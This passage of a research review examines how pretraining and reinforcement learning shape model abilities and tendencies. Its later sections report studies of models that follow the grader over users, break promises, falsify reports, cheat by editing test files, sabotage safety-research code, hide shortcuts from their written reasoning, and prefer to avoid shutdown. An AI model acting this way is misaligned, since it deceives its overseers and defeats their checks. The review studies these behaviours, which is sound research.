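Yue and colleagues trained their 7-billion-weight model for at most 450 steps on 2,000 problems, and most of the other experiments described so far were also small. Developers of current models run reinforcement learning for weeks on thousands of processors. A short run can end before the model improves; in Sun and colleagues' puzzle experiment, fewer than 1% of attempts succeeded for about 450 steps before the success rate jumped. The pass@k results from small runs may therefore not hold for the largest models.

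### How developers divide computing time

Lambert compared the GPU-hours that three models used for pretraining and for reinforcement learning. A GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour. The models included Beam, from Reflection AI, and Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines Lab.

| Model | Pretraining (million GPU-hours) | Reinforcement learning (million GPU-hours) | Ratio of reinforcement learning to pretraining |
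|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 2.66 | 0.14 | About 0.05 |
| Beam, October 2026 | Under 4.1 | About 7.1 | Over 1.7 |
| Inkling 2 Small, November 2026 | About 0.11 (estimate) | About 0.44 | About 4 (estimate) |

The figures for Beam match those in Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which gives 6,144 GPUs for just under four weeks of pretraining and about 10,500 GPUs for four weeks of reinforcement learning. The ratio for Inkling 2 Small is less certain, because Lambert estimated how many GPUs Thinking Machines Lab used for pretraining. It also reflects the small amount of pretraining compute more than a huge reinforcement learning run. The model's reinforcement learning took about three times as many GPU-hours as R1's, while its pretraining took about a twenty-fourth as many as R1's base model, though the chips differ. The company's *Introducing Inkling 2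 Small* (2026) credits the model's gains to every step of training, including more efficient pretraining and "a large, unified RL run".

GPU-hours also overstate how much calculation reinforcement learning does. Lambert points out that they ignore how busy the processors are, and that reinforcement learning spends much of its time sampling answers, so its share of the arithmetic is smaller than its share of GPU-hours. In a rough calculation for Beam, each token takes about 6 operations per active weight in pretraining and about 8 in reinforcement learning without a reference copy. Reflection AI pretrained Beam on 23.8 trillion tokens, so with 100 million rollouts, the two stages would need equal arithmetic only if the average rollout were about 180,000 tokens long. At an average of 30,000 tokens, reinforcement learning would need about a sixth as much arithmetic as pretraining, despite using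 more GPU-hours.

Lambert reproduces an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that pretraining falls from 67% of the combined computing of Anthropic and OpenAI in early 2024 to 7% in late 2026, while post-training, including reinforcement learning, rises from 5% to 55%. The figures for the later quarters are projections. The estimate covers all of the companies' work, and a company can reuse one pretrained network in many reinforcement learning runs, so the percentages don't give the split for any one model.

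None of these shares measures how much each stage contributed to what a model can do. R1-Zero improved greatly on AIME with very little compute compared with pretraining, but the same run would have achieved nothing if it had started from random weights.

### Beam's 100 million rollouts

Beam is a transformer with 501 billion weights, of which 23 billion process any one token. After Beam's pretraining and mid-training, Reflection AI fine-tuned it briefly on correct answers from an earlier version of the model. These examples taught it the required formats and gave it some reasoning habits to start from. The team then used a method similar to GRPO to train it on nearly a million tasks, including mathematics, science, programming and work with software tools. This run produced over 100 million rollouts, about 19 times as many as R1-Zero's run.

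Reflection AI reports that scores improved throughout the run without plateauing. On DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark, pass@1 rose from 35% when the run was 79% complete to 41% at the end. The trained model also beat the fine-tuned starting model when their answers were about equally long, so longer answers can't explain the whole gain, though they might have for R1-Zero.

Some of the improvement spread to tasks that reinforcement learning had not yet covered. The score on BrowseComp, which tests whether a model can find obscure facts on the web, rose from 50.1 to 57.9 before the run included any searching or browsing tasks. The team trained only on mathematics, science and competitive programming for a quarter of the run, and then only on software engineering for a shorter stretch. Scores on the subjects left out held steady in both periods.

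Beam had probably imitated successful web searches before reinforcement learning began, because the earlier fine-tuning examples covered all the training subjects, including web search. Reflection AI's description of Beam as having developed web browsing "organically" is therefore slightly overstated. The later gain still suggests that practice on other tasks made the model better at using a skill already covered in fine-tuning.

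The run also gives some evidence on whether reinforcement learning makes a model's writing more uniform. If it did so everywhere, the model's own tokens should have become easier for it to predict. Instead, the average loss on those tokens rose from 0.37 to 0.50. Separating the tokens by type explains most of the rise:

| Type of token | Average loss at the start | Average loss at the end |
|---|---|---|
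| Reasoning | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| Final answer | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| All tokens | 0.37 | 0.50 |

If these were the only two types, the averages imply that reasoning grew from about 32% of the tokens to about 70%. The model's tokens stayed about as varied during reasoning, while those at the end of a response became almost completely predictable. The mixture of tasks changed five times during the run, so the two columns don't describe the same problems. Varied tokens also don't guarantee varied solutions, since a model can word one method in many ways.

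A run of this size can find much rarer successes than a small experiment can. At a success rate of one in a million, 100 million rollouts would contain about 100 successes, compared with about five in R1-Zero's run. But Reflection AI filtered out tasks that were too hard or too easy for the model, looking for ones on which some rollouts in a group succeeded and others failed. It discarded computer terminal tasks that a strong model failed repeatedly, and it added harder software engineering tasks late in the run. This resembles the training at the edge of competence that Zhang, Neubig and Yue recommend. It lets a model reach harder problems in stages, but it gives little direct evidence about problems that the starting model always fails.

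The learning curves for Beam show pass@1, so they can't settle the dispute over elicitation. Settling it would require a test that allows many attempts and gives the starting model the same tools. A search engine or a program's output adds information to the rollout that the model didn't write, so a base model without these tools would fail many tasks for reasons unrelated to reward.

### MAI-Thinking-1 and human-written data

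Beam had learned from reasoning traces before its reinforcement learning began, so some of its later gain could come from making habits in those traces more reliable. Microsoft's AI division set out to avoid this. *MAI-Thinking-1*, its technical report from June 2026, describes a model with about a trillion weights, 35 billion of them active for each token. The division pretrained the model on 30 trillion tokens of web pages, books, academic papers, code and other human writing.

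In pretraining, the team used no text generated by language models, and it tried to remove such text from the pages it collected. It then mid-trained the model on a further 3.55 trillion tokens selected from the same collection, with more weight on science and mathematics. DeepSeek's pretraining data, by contrast, included pages with many answers written by OpenAI's models.

According to Microsoft AI, the model began reinforcement learning with "no prior exposure to reasoning traces". The team trained three specialist versions, one for science and mathematics, one for programming with tools, and one for helpfulness and safety, then combined them into one model. It kept only problems that the model solved some of the time. It also used self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own outputs, and says this helped sustain runs of thousands of steps. The final model scored 97.0% on AIME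 2025 and 87.7% on LiveCodeBench.

This is good evidence that a model can reach a very high level without first imitating another model's chains of thought. It also counts against the view that every recent gain comes from recovering habits learned from synthetic data. Wang and colleagues attributed the effect of the opening word "Okay" in Olmo to synthetic reasoning traces, which Microsoft AI deliberately left out of MAI-Thinking-1's base model. That base model is one of the most serious attempts to make the "true base model" that Lambert doubts still exists.

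However, a model that has seen no machine-written traces may still have seen a lot of reasoning. Textbooks and papers contain worked solutions, and during pretraining the model saw about 300 billion tokens of high-quality mathematics an average of five times. For mid-training, the team kept documents that were technically correct and showed at least an intermediate depth of reasoning, and dropped those that only stated facts. Textbooks don't usually show the author making and correcting mistakes, so these documents probably contain less visible checking and backtracking than a reasoning model's output, but they do contain the methods the model needs for AIME.

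Some machine-written reasoning may also have got past the filters. The web pages run to September 2025, eight months after R1's release, and no filter catches every page containing a chatbot's answer. The pages may also include answers to the AIME 2025 exam, held that February, which could have raised the model's score on it. The model's 94.5% on AIME 2026 is better evidence, since the web pages predate that exam and only the books and journals extend beyond it. Leaked answers therefore probably don't explain much of the result.

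As with Beam, the learning curves show pass@1, so they can't show how much of the gain is elicitation. The team compares its base model with others by how well each predicts unseen text. On a private mathematics collection, its base model scored 0.384 bits per byte and DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored 0.379 (lower is better). This shows that the base model was strong, but not whether it could have solved an AIME problem once in a thousand tries.

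### Thirty-six training combinations in chess

Developers can't afford to repeat a run like Beam's dozens of times with different amounts of pretraining. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) used chess to do this on a small scale. They wrote each move as four tokens that gave the piece, its starting square, its destination and any special event such as check. They pretrained transformers with 5 million to 1 billion weights to predict the moves in games people played on the website Lichess.

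These games contain no explanations, so Shen and colleagues made their own chains of thought. A pretrained model proposed several continuations from a given position. A program merged them into a tree of moves and wrote it out branch by branch, followed by the best line. SFT on these examples taught the models to consider alternatives entirely in chess notation before moving. The researchers then trained the models with GRPO on puzzles with known solutions. The reward was 1 if every move in the answer was right and 0 otherwise.

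The main comparison used 36 combinations of model size and amount of pretraining, with four sizes from 20 million to 680 million weights. The team ran reinforcement learning on each for 1,000 to 5,000 steps. This let them find the best split between pretraining and reinforcement learning for any total compute budget.

With a small compute budget, spending nearly all of it on pretraining worked best, because a weak starting model gained little from reinforcement learning. As the budget grew, more pretraining helped less, and moving compute to reinforcement learning gave better results. For the model with 20 million weights, reinforcement learning's share of the compute behind the best result at each budget rose from 5% to 32%. Shen and colleagues measured compute in arithmetic operations, so these shares are not directly comparable with Lambert's figures in GPU-hours.

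That result was for pass@1. With 16 attempts per puzzle, the smallest of the four models improved quickly at first and then slowly. The larger models' pass@16 stayed nearly flat and sometimes fell slightly, and extra pretraining often raised it more than the same amount of reinforcement learning did. So in chess, the pattern Yue and colleagues found held under much longer training, at least for these model sizes. The best way to use more compute depended on whether the goal was a correct first answer or at least one correct answer in several attempts.

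### Predicting the score after reinforcement learning

Shen and colleagues summarised their results in a formula. Let $N$ be the number of weights, $T$ the number of pretraining tokens, $L$ the loss after pretraining and $C$ the computation spent on reinforcement learning. The predicted pass@1 is

$$R(C, N, T) = f(L) + g(N,T)\,\big(\log_{10} C - \log_{10} C_{\text{ref}}\big),$$

where $C_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed reference amount of $10^{20}$ operations. The first term is the score at that reference amount. The second is the gain from each tenfold increase in computation. If a model scores 30% at the reference amount and gains 8 points per tenfold increase, it would score 22% with a tenth of the computation and 38% with ten times as much.

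Pretraining affected both terms. Models with lower pretraining loss scored higher after the same amount of reinforcement learning, with a rank correlation of up to 0.99 in magnitude. Models pretrained on more tokens also improved faster, though this correlation was weaker, at 0.84. Pretraining loss predicted the score after a lot of reinforcement learning better than the score before any. This is consistent with the idea that pretraining gives a model potential that shows only after further training, but also with the idea that better pretraining makes a model learn faster.

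Shen and colleagues found the same pattern in mathematics. They pretrained one model with 1 billion weights on mostly mathematical text, and saved 14 versions between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens. They then trained each version with SFT on worked solutions and reinforcement learning on about 25,000 problems. Versions with lower pretraining loss scored higher after reinforcement learning, and versions with more pretraining improved faster.

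Their fitted formula suggests that the best share of compute for reinforcement learning would be about 20% for a 50-million-weight model and 28% for one with 680 million. They extended these calculations to budgets of $10^{21}$ operations. Beam's pretraining alone took roughly 3,000 times that, so the formula can't establish the best division for Beam.

Microsoft AI's experience with pretraining data shows how such an extrapolation can fail. Its team compared a mixture with more science text to one with more code. In small experiments, models trained on the science mixture were better at predicting unseen science text. But when the team trained two models with 23 billion active weights on about 20 trillion tokens each, the one trained on the code mixture overtook the other partway through. The team suspects that two repetitive science collections had helped the small models, but that the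 large models had little left to learn from them.

Pretraining loss may not capture everything that matters for reinforcement learning. Microsoft AI ended pretraining with a higher learning rate than usual because this gave better results after reinforcement learning. Tuning pretraining in this way makes it even harder to tell how much each stage contributed to a model's abilities.

### Straight lines and ceilings

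A score can't rise by the same amount with every tenfold increase forever, because it can't exceed 100%. Khatri and colleagues (2025) proposed a different law, which Shen and colleagues describe as a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off. One way to write such a curve is

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}.$$

Here $R_0$ is the score before reinforcement learning, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the amount of compute at which the model has made half its possible gain, and $B$ sets how steep the curve is. The ceiling $A$ is the score the model would approach with unlimited training under the same recipe.

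The ceiling is hard to estimate from the early part of a run. The table shows two imaginary models that both start at 20% and have $B = 1$. The first has a ceiling of 60% and reaches its halfway point at 1 unit of computation. The second has a ceiling of 100% and reaches its halfway point at 2 units.

| Computation | Score with a ceiling of 60% | Score with a ceiling of 100% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 20.4 | 20.4 |
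| 0.1 | 23.6 | 23.8 |
| 1 | 40.0 | 46.7 |
| 10 | 56.4 | 86.7 |
| 100 | 59.6 | 98.4 |

Someone who stopped at 0.1 units could not tell the two apart. This is why Shen and colleagues used straight lines for most of their runs, which ended before the curves levelled off. Likewise, Beam's steady improvement shows only that the run ended below its ceiling, not how high the ceiling was.

A ceiling in pass@1 alone would not show that reinforcement learning only elicits what the base model can do, because the ceiling could be well above the base model's pass@k. Shen and colleagues could fit the full sigmoid only for their models with 20 million weights, where lower pretraining loss predicted a higher ceiling. This suggests that extra reinforcement learning doesn't fully make up for weak pretraining.

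### Chess moves the model rarely chose

Chess also lets a researcher list every legal move and measure how likely the model is to choose each one. Shen and colleagues first tested whether reinforcement learning had simply raised each move's probability to a power, as Karan and Du's sampling method does with the probabilities of whole answers. Training sharpened the models' choices on average, but a single exponent fitted only moderately well because some positions changed much more than others.

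They then looked at what happened to the correct move in each position, and picked out three kinds of change:

- The correct move was already among the model's top three and became more likely.
- The correct move had a probability below 5% and rose into the top three.
- The correct move stayed outside the top three while a wrong move that the model already favoured became more likely.

On easy puzzles, the first kind was by far the most common. The second and third became more frequent on harder puzzles. This helps explain the flat pass@16 curves, since training enabled the model to find some correct moves but also further entrenched some mistakes.

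The second kind of change may not be the discovery of new moves, because the 5% cutoff can include moves the model already plays occasionally. A model that plays a move 4% of the time has a 48% chance of playing it at least once in 16 attempts, and a 99.5% chance in 128. By most standards, making a single move like this more common is elicitation. But if a puzzle needs three such moves in a row, the model would solve it only once in about 16,000 attempts. Making each move common could then let the model find a whole solution in a practical number of attempts for the first time.

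The comparison also starts from the model after SFT, not from the base model. The fine-tuning examples could have made some good moves less likely, in which case reinforcement learning would partly have restored them.

The written chains of thought also changed unevenly. After reinforcement learning, the models were better at the search they had learned from the SFT examples. They considered more alternatives, proposed better moves and more often settled on the best move they had considered. But they did not look further ahead, and they still struggled with lines longer than five moves.

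### One bit per rollout

An argument from information theory suggests that reinforcement learning can't teach a model much however long it runs. A reward of 0 or 1 carries at most one bit, and it carries less if the outcome is predictable. When a rollout succeeds with probability $p$, the average information in its reward is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

A reward that only marks an answer right or wrong carries at most 1 bit per rollout when the model's chance of success is $p = 0.5$, and at most 0.08 bits when $p = 0.01$. A run of 100 million rollouts therefore yields at most 100 million bits, or 12.5 megabytes, about which answers are right. If each token of Beam's pretraining text carried one bit that the model could not already predict, pretraining would have supplied about 240,000 times as much.

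The bits also take a long time to collect. Half of Beam's rollouts took longer than about 12 minutes, and about 2% took more than an hour. The reward included a small penalty for length, so it carried slightly more than one bit, but the extra information was about brevity, not how to solve the task.

However, most of the information in a text has little to do with solving problems. Much of it concerns the choice of words, names and layout, as Morris and colleagues argue when they compare SFT with reinforcement learning. A pretrained model may also need very little extra information. In Vergara-Browne and colleagues' tests, 151-kilobyte programs were enough for some tasks. A program of that size holds about 1.2 million bits, and the upper limit for Beam's run is about 80 times that.

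The limit also applies only to information from outside the model. A model can gain skill by computing the consequences of information it already has. Shen and colleagues recall that DeepMind's AlphaZero started without any human games and became stronger than earlier programs by playing against itself. Its only feedback from each game was who had won. The rules of chess or Go fit on a page and determine what good play is, but working it out takes an enormous amount of calculation. Mathematics is similar, since the statement of a problem already determines its answer. The model does that calculation during a rollout, and the reward only indicates whether it went well.

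More reinforcement learning is a poor way to teach a model facts that it can't look up or work out, and a much better way to improve procedures that it can practise. Suppose a model has to learn an arbitrary six-digit number, which contains only about 20 bits of information. If the model guesses at random and the only feedback is "right" or "wrong", it would need hundreds of thousands of attempts on average. One sentence of pretraining text could supply the number.

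### Crediting new mathematical results

In 2026, AI systems proved mathematical results that nobody had proved before. A model can't have copied such a proof whole from its training data, so the ability to find it may have come from reinforcement learning. It may also have come from pretraining, since a new proof can combine known methods and a base model may be able to produce each step. The finished model and its proof are not enough to determine which explanation is right.

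A small gain in reliability at each step can greatly improve a model's chance of completing a long proof. If a proof takes 1,000 steps, raising the model's success rate on each step from 99% to 99.9% raises its chance of completing the proof from about one in 23,000 to 37%, even if the model learns no new method.

To separate the effects of pretraining and reinforcement learning, a developer would have to run the base model, the model after supervised fine-tuning and the final model on the same problem, with the same budget, tools and human help. Formal proofs suit this comparison because a computer can check every line.

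## Where behavioural tendencies come from

A model can be capable of something and still rarely do it. Almost any chatbot could flatter a user or falsify a report, so developers want to know how often it does and in what circumstances. Pass@k is a poor measure of this, because a model will produce nearly any kind of bad reply at least once in a thousand attempts. The relevant measure is how often the behaviour occurs on the first attempt.

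A tendency may already be common in the base model because of the text it learned from. Reward may also make a rare behaviour common. Or a behaviour may be a side effect of training on something else, as when a model that has learned to cheat on coding tests also becomes dishonest in other situations.

### Flattery and self-preservation in base models

Tendencies are hard to measure in a base model because it has no settled character. It continues whatever document it is given, so its answer to "Do you mind being shut down?" depends on who seems to be writing, and can be very different in a computer manual than in a science fiction story.

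*Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), by Perez and colleagues at Anthropic, was an early attempt to trace where behavioural tendencies come from. The researchers gave models a short biography of a user, followed by a question on which such a person would probably have a view. Their largest models, with 52 billion weights, matched the user's likely view more than 90% of the time on questions about philosophy and language-processing research. The pretrained model did this about as often as versions trained with reinforcement learning on human preferences, so the reward had not created the habit. However, more preference training did make models more likely to express a wish to avoid being shut down.

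The flattery result did not hold for OpenAI's base models. In 2023 the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist asked them the same questions and found no flattery at any model size. Next-token training therefore doesn't automatically produce flattery. The difference could come from the training text or from how the prompts presented the conversation.

These are old models. The source of a newer model's tendencies is harder to identify because recent web pages can contain chatbots' answers, as DeepSeek's pretraining data did. If one company's chatbot learned to flatter users through reinforcement learning, another company's base model could learn to do the same by predicting that chatbot's text. The second model would then have the tendency before any reinforcement learning of its own, even though it originally came from the first model's reward.

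### Changing what the text says about AI

A better test is to change the pretraining text and keep everything else the same. Tice, Radmard and colleagues did this with 6.9-billion-parameter models in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026). They added synthetic documents about badly behaved AI systems to the training text of some models, and documents about well-behaved systems to the training text of others. The models trained on documents about bad behaviour chose misaligned actions more often. Among those trained on documents about good behaviour, the rate fell from 45% to 9%. Post-training reduced these differences but did not remove them.

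So text about AI can affect how a model behaves when it is placed in the role of an AI. The experiment doesn't show how much of a commercial model's behaviour comes from such text, since the researchers deliberately used far more of it than training data ordinarily contains. It also doesn't show what happens during a long run of reinforcement learning.

*Toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, from the research group Geodesic, addresses that second question. The group studies the tendencies a model has after pretraining, mid-training and initial SFT, just before heavy reinforcement learning. Its toy model illustrates a rich-get-richer effect, in which behaviours that start out common have an advantage.

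### How reward changes the frequency of a behaviour

Reflection AI used a similar idea to predict how the tendencies of its model Beam would change. Recent industry reports had found that most safety-relevant behaviours were already in place after SFT. The company agreed that the SFT model was informative, but found that reinforcement learning could dramatically change how often a behaviour occurred. It made better predictions by combining a behaviour's frequency in the SFT model with its advantage under the reward.

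The formula, which borrows from population genetics, follows from how GRPO works. Let $q$ be the share of rollouts that show a behaviour, and $\bar A$ their average advantage. Each batch changes the behaviour's log-weight by

$$\Delta\theta = \kappa\eta\, q\,\bar A,$$

where $\kappa\eta$ is a single constant for the training recipe. The behaviour gains more when it is common, because more rollouts push it up.

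Advantages within a GRPO group average to zero, so a positive average for rollouts with the behaviour means a negative one for the rest. If $g$ is the gap between the two averages, they are $(1-q)g$ and $-qg$. The log-weight of showing the behaviour then rises by $\kappa\eta\, g\, q(1-q)$, and the log-weight of not showing it falls by the same amount. The log-odds $L$ of the behaviour therefore change at the rate

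$$\frac{dL}{dt} \approx 2\kappa\eta\, g\, q(1-q).$$

The sign of $g$ determines whether the behaviour spreads or declines, and the starting share strongly affects how fast. The table shows how long a rewarded behaviour would take to reach half of all rollouts if the gap stayed constant.

| Share of rollouts at the start | Time to reach 50%, relative to the first row |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1 |
| 1% | 8 |
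| 0.1% | 76 |

Two models given the same reward could therefore end up behaving very differently. If training stops after 10 units of time, the behaviour that began at 1% has become dominant, while the one that began at 0.1% is still rare. Attributing one percentage of the result to pretraining and another to reward would be misleading, because their effects multiply.

The same formula implies that reward removes rare behaviours slowly. With a constant penalty, reducing an unwanted behaviour from 10% to 1% of rollouts takes about seven times as long as reducing it from 50% to 10%, because fewer and fewer rollouts show it. Later training therefore may not reliably remove misbehaviour that occurs at a low rate after SFT.

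Reflection AI compared predicted and actual changes across 318 post-training runs and reports that changes in the reward function accurately predicted the suppression of misbehaviour. The formula is still an approximation, because it treats a behaviour as a single unit with one weight, while a real network may link that behaviour to others. The gap can also change as the model's other behaviours change.

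It also assumes that the behaviour occurs at all. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) studied an artificial world in which an agent had to switch to a different action after failing, despite habits it had learned earlier. The agent learned to switch only when the expected number of GRPO rollout groups containing a success with the new action was above a threshold. Otherwise, it kept its old habit. Agents that learned to switch also did so under other rules, because every success strengthened the same shared mechanism.

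In the researchers' first look at OLMo-3-7B, the model switched less after one failure when its prior habit was stronger, and post-training made it switch more. Both results were in the expected direction. But the model could not yet play whole games reliably, so the count remains untested in a model with ordinary pretraining.

### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

Reinforcement learning might favour a motive as well as particular actions. A motive here is whatever the model's behaviour depends on, and it needn't involve feelings or wishes. Suppose one model writes tidy code because its users want it, and another writes the same code because the grader, the program that scores its answers, gives tidy code a higher score. Both earn the same reward, so training can't easily favour one over the other. Researchers call the second model a reward-seeker.

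Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a quantitative framework for describing which training pressures make a trait more or less common, so that developers could change the pressure responsible. The researchers checked the framework on several reinforcement learning pipelines and models. It predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

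A rough calculation shows why the variety of training environments could matter. Suppose each environment has its own trick for scoring well, which the model tries in 5% of rollouts there. Working out what the grader wants succeeds in every environment, but the model tries this general strategy in only 0.05% of rollouts. With 10 equally common environments, each trick appears in 0.5% of all rollouts, ten times as often as the general strategy. With 1,000 environments, each trick appears in 0.005%, a tenth as often as the general strategy. Each trick is as common as the general strategy at 100 environments, or at 1,000 if the general strategy starts out ten times rarer.

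*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with its own toy model. Even when reward-seeking reasoning starts out very rare, enough variety lets it dominate by the end of training. The boundary between the cases where it dominates and those where it doesn't is close to a straight line when its initial frequency and the amount of variety are both plotted on logarithmic scales.

This argument depends on the general strategy earning as much reward as the tricks, and on the tricks having little in common. Honest problem-solving also works in many environments, and may start out far more common than reasoning about the grader. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that reward-seeking is one of a family of motives that this kind of selection would favour equally, and that it is far from certain any of them will arise.

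### The o3 checkpoints

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) looked for reward-seeking in four checkpoints, or saved versions, from one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training.

The researchers changed what a model treats as true about its grader to see whether its behaviour would change too. They generated thousands of documents, such as news articles, style guides and meeting transcripts, that described fictional preferences. In one version, the grader preferred single quotation marks in code and users preferred double ones. In the other, the preferences were reversed. They fine-tuned a separate copy of the same checkpoint on each version, using the ordinary next-token loss. The documents described only what people or graders wanted and never showed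 an AI acting on those preferences, so the model could not copy the behaviour from them.

The two parties had to want conflicting things. In early trials, the researchers gave models documents about only one party, and the models inferred that the others wanted the same thing. A model that learned "the grader likes single quotation marks" might then use them to please the user.

For a coding feature $f$, let $R_1$ be how often the model uses it when the grader prefers it and the other party doesn't, and $R_2$ how often when the preferences are reversed. The measure is the log-odds gap

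$$\Delta_f = \log\frac{R_1}{1-R_1} - \log\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}.$$

A positive gap means that the model follows the grader over the other authority. Højmark and colleagues used three coding-style choices with no right answer, and compared the grader with users, OpenAI's leadership and fictional European laws. Each combination of style choice, pair of authorities and direction needed its own copy of the model, for a total of 36 copies of each checkpoint.

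Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap between the grader and each of the other three authorities grew in the grader's favour during the run. When the documents set two of the other authorities against each other, such as users and leadership, the gap changed comparatively little. This comparison is the most useful control in the study because, if later checkpoints had only become better at absorbing the documents, their response to every authority should have grown. The increase in the grader's favour was clearest on short Python problems and much less certain on two of the other main tests.

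In the next test, honesty conflicts with finishing the task. A supervisor asks the model to promise not to use a certain file-editing tool, but the model can complete its work only by using it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise after training on each version of the documents.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty (%) | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion (%) |
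|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40 | 24 |
| Late in the run | 87 | 9 |

Changing the documents roughly doubled the early checkpoint's odds of breaking the promise and multiplied the late checkpoint's odds by about 68. The late checkpoint's written reasoning often made the choice explicit. A second test, about falsifying regulatory reports, showed a similar pattern.

During reinforcement learning, the model's honesty came to depend more on what the grader rewards. When the documents described a grader that rewards honesty, the late checkpoint broke fewer promises than the early one, so the model did not simply become less honest. A developer who tested the late checkpoint in a setting where honesty seemed to earn reward could therefore get a very reassuring result that would not hold elsewhere.

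The 87% was also close to the late checkpoint's rate before it had seen any of the documents. Most of the gap comes from the other copy, which became honest after training on about 20 million tokens of text. Next-token training on claims about the grader therefore greatly changed behaviour, but only in a model that extensive reinforcement learning had already made sensitive to such claims.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b to please a known authority. The measurement identified the correct authority in most cases. The exception was the version trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four tests. The researchers attribute this partly to the original model already leaning that way.

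The evidence on o3 comes from a single run and mostly from short programming tasks. The researchers had to adjust their documents many times to get reliable results, so a model that shows no gap might just have failed to recall what it read. The earliest checkpoint had already been through some reinforcement learning, so the study shows that the tendency grew but not where it began.

### Cheating on tests and wider misbehaviour

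The same study found that training on one kind of behaviour can change another. Redwood Research had trained two models with RLVR on coding tasks, and both learned to pass by editing the test files instead of solving the problem. On short Python problems, Højmark and colleagues compared how often each model wrote lists in the grader's preferred style under the two versions of the documents. For gpt-oss-120b, the average difference rose from 33 percentage points in the original model to 86 in the model that had learned to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, it rose from 2 to 15.

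The documents never mentioned test files, and how a model writes lists has nothing to do with cheating. The models had apparently learned something broader than a trick for passing tests, such as a disposition to give graders what they want. The smaller change in Kimi K2.5 matches Redwood Research's impression that this model absorbed the training less deeply, though the documents were about OpenAI and may have suited the other model better.

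Anthropic had already found a more serious case of trained behaviour spreading to other situations. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues taught a pretrained model about ways of cheating on coding tasks, through synthetic documents or the prompt. They then applied reinforcement learning in real coding environments that Anthropic uses for training, choosing ones they knew allowed such cheating. The model learned to cheat, as expected. Although the training had not rewarded it for doing so, it also began to cooperate with malicious users and reason about harmful goals, and when asked to work on code for safety research, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time.

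Safety training on ordinary conversations made the model behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. It worked much better to change the prompt during reinforcement learning to say that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared. The researchers call this method inoculation prompting.

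The reward and the cheating were the same with and without the new prompt, so neither can explain the difference in wider misbehaviour. The prompt changed whether cheating broke a rule. A network can respond to that change only if it already connects rule-breaking in one setting with bad conduct in others, and it presumably learned that connection from human writing. Højmark and colleagues describe the technique as a partial remedy and cite work by Dubiński and colleagues in which undesirable behaviour still spread.

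Good behaviour can spread as well. Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI built realistic conversations, in fields such as health, education and law, that encourage a model to be dishonest, overconfident or closed to correction, and rewarded it for avoiding these behaviours. A model whose reinforcement learning included a small amount of this material did better on more than 80% of over 50 tests of alignment and beneficial conduct than a model trained with the same amount of computation but without the material.

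Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, repeated the experiment with open models. GPT-OSS-20B improved in fields left out of training and on general alignment tests, and it became more robust to prompts telling it to play a harmful character. The training took only 100 steps of GRPO, or about 51,000 rollouts. Two newer models improved much less. Samyani and Jozdien suggest that their synthetic conversations were not good enough to teach these models much, and that the models had less room to improve. If the second explanation is right, a reward's wider effects depend on the tendencies already in place, just as gains in reasoning did in the experiments on pretraining data.

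### When the penalty falls on the reasoning

A reward can also change what a model writes about its behaviour more than it changes the behaviour itself. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google cites this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

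This result is unsurprising given how the policy gradient works. Suppose a model takes a shortcut and mentions it in 40% of rollouts, takes it silently in 10%, and does the task properly in the other 50%. A penalty that applies only when the model mentions the shortcut might cut the first group's weight from 40 to 10. After rescaling, the three groups make up 14%, 14% and 71% of rollouts. Mentioned shortcuts have fallen by almost two-thirds, but all shortcuts together have fallen only from 50% to 29%, and silent ones have become more common even though nothing rewarded silence. If the shortcuts also help the model reach answers that earn reward, silent shortcuts will become more common still.

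In this training, the model's reasoning made the penalty look much more effective than it was. Relying on written reasoning can also mislead researchers about reward-seeking. On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, the early and late o3 checkpoints wrote about graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts, but their behaviour depended on the grader to very different degrees. Højmark and colleagues also cite an Anthropic report on Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor of the network's activations found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading.

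### Characters from pretraining or new motives

Some researchers explain these findings by saying that pretraining teaches a network to imitate many characters and post-training selects among them. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* draws on one version of this idea, the persona selection model. On this account, the network simulates a character using high-level features that lie between the prompt and the features that choose individual tokens. Reward that strengthens an action also strengthens the character features that were active at the time, which strengthens the character's other tendencies too.

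This explains well why the misbehaviour in Anthropic's experiment was so broad. A character who cheats against the rules is also likely to deceive and sabotage, while one who cheats with permission may be decent. Research on models' internals also supports this explanation. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), researchers at OpenAI found a feature that became more active in models that had turned broadly misaligned after narrow fine-tuning. In ordinary pretraining text, the feature responded most to the words of morally dubious characters. Strengthening or weakening it made the misbehaviour more or less common.

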